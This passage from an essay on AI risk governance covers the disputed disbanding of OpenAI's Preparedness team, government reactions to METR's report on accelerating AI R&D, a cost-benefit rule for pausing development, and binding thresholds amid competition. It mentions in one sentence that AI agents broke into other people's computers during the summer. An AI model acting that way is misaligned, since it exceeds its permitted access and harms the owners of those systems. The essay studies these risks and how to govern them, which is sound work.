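OpenAI's ability to apply its thresholds also depends on the people who measure the risks. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness, its team for assessing catastrophic risks, a month earlier and moved senior staff to other teams. OpenAI denied this. A spokesperson said the leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to its head of safety (ETV Bharat, *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*, 2026). Constantin (2026) also treats the matter as disputed in *OpenAI preparedness team*. The work seems to have continued in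 some form, but outsiders can't tell whether anyone still has the job of comparing the risks and objecting to a release.

### Governments, and the reaction to METR's report

Governments mostly responded with voluntary arrangements. The White House accord that six companies signed in September calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but no court can enforce it. Four days earlier, the United States had announced a channel to China for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on the technology, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. A direct channel could save days in a crisis. Neither arrangement appears to commit anyone to a specific action when AI reaches a given level of capability.

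METR's November report had a large effect on forecasters, even though no disaster accompanied its measurements. Even METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 15–30% during the year. Mowshowitz was puzzled that people needed the report, because the companies had been saying much the same for months. One likely explanation is that people trust an outsider who has seen the data more than a company describing its own progress.

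The report had less effect on politicians. Eight days after METR published it, the leaders of the EU's 27 countries met in Dublin for their first summit on AI. Geoffrey Hinton was due to tell them that Christiano now thought AI might surpass people within 18 months. But the leaders had come mainly to discuss how to catch up with the United States and China, according to Freedom Bunker's *That's Terrifying* (2026), and a dispute over peace talks on Ukraine threatened to dominate the day.

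In a letter on 30 November, the UK AI Security Institute warned the Prime Minister that using AI to build AI could greatly speed up progress in 2027, and that it had no reliable evidence that existing safeguards would control stronger systems. Inc. Russia reports that the institute also acknowledged that a shortage of chips or data could slow progress, and that many of the figures came from AI companies. The institute promised draft standards within weeks, but these will be voluntary.

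In the United States, Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote in late November that superintelligence was arriving and that the next year would be crucial. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Yassamin Ansari responded by calling for a pause in advanced AI development. Sanders had already introduced a bill in September to ban superintelligence. In Common Dreams, the statistician Will Fithian criticized Wang for not saying that Meta would slow down or that the government should make it do so.

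METR's report of faster progress led to letters, forecasts and calls for action, but no company appears to have paused anything because of it. This is weak evidence about what companies will do later, since only about a month had passed by early December. In the summer, by contrast, companies stopped work within weeks when their agents broke into other people's computers.

### The cost of a false alarm

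Acting on every warning would do harm, because some warnings would be false. In 1976, the US government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu epidemic that never came. The vaccine caused roughly one extra case of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can paralyse, for every 100,000 people who received it. The government stopped the campaign within three months, and the episode damaged trust in vaccination.

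Some false alarms about AI have been less damaging. In 2019, OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2 because it feared misuse, then released it nine months later after seeing no strong evidence of it. The delay did little harm, although people who think AI companies exaggerate their products' dangers still cite it.

A simple rule shows when a response is worth its cost. Let *p* be the chance that the danger is real, *s* the chance that the response would prevent it, *C* the cost of responding and *L* the loss if nobody stops the danger. Responding is worthwhile if

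p × s × L > C

Suppose a two-week pause has a 10% chance of preventing a loss 1,000 times as large as the pause's cost. The pause is then worthwhile if the danger is more than 1% likely to be real. A year-long pause costs about 26 times as much. If it has a 50% chance of working, it is worthwhile when the danger is more than about 5% likely to be real. These numbers are invented, but the pattern holds widely. Small precautions are justified on weaker evidence than expensive ones. By this rule, when its security tool raised an alarm in June, OpenAI should have been willing to stop a cybersecurity test for a few days.

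A pause in developing stronger models may also be less disruptive than people expect. Rodriguez points out that everyone could keep using existing models, and that businesses are far from exhausting what those can do. But a long pause would delay any contributions better models might have made to medicine and science. If the pause followed a false alarm, it would also be harder to persuade people to act on the next warning.

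### Binding actions to thresholds

Katja Grace and the researchers who studied an intelligence explosion proposed deciding on a response in advance. This shortens the response time because most of the decisions have already been made. Teige argues that governments should enforce the safeguards.

To follow a shared rule, companies need a common measure of progress. In November 2026, OpenAI published figures on its models' perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text it has not seen, and proposed that companies use it to pace their progress, according to Mowshowitz in *AI #196*. Perplexity takes little computation to calculate, and a company can measure it well before releasing a model. However, it covers only the first stage of training, so a company could stay within a perplexity limit and still make its models much more capable through the reinforcement learning that follows.

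The best objection to binding commitments is that a careful company that stops at a threshold may let a less careful rival get ahead. The world would then be no safer, and the careful company would have lost its influence. According to Rodriguez, every week that a company waits, a rival can release a better model and attract its customers, investors and researchers. Anthropic's new condition about having a lead is a response to this problem. So is a clause that OpenAI added to its rules in 2025, which allows it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, and would announce the adjustment publicly.

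Each of these exceptions is reasonable for a company acting alone, but together they are dangerous. If every company may relax its safeguards when a rival does, the least careful developer can lead the others to relax theirs and effectively set the standard for all.

A law that applied to every developer would remove the competition problem within one country, but the politics are difficult. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Dario Amodei's call to slow down, while President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed it. Companies could instead promise to stop if the others stop, with outside evaluators checking all of them. That would answer the objection about competition as long as every serious developer joined.

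The AI Futures Project proposed a slowdown for the United States and China that would delay superintelligence until 2040. China would have to take part eventually. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the proposal, told Axios' *First look* that companies should be open about everything except the trained models, so that others could check their work. He also accepted that his audience would probably not listen. If it did, the slowdown would provide the time that most other responses lack, since even a new treaty might be ready by 2040.

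Rules fixed in advance can also turn out to be wrong, as Anthropic implied when it defended its revisions. This is a good reason to allow changes, but it doesn't justify letting a company change a threshold just as its model reaches it. A regulator could require that any weaker threshold apply only to models whose training begins after the change.

Stopping late also carries a security risk. Christiano warned that if a company built a very powerful model and then stopped, somebody might steal the model or the methods behind it, because the leading laboratories are not secure enough. A last-minute pause could therefore leave the most dangerous system with whoever was least willing to pause. He wants companies to slow down until their security is good enough for a later stop to work, so companies would have to meet some security thresholds before their models become that capable.
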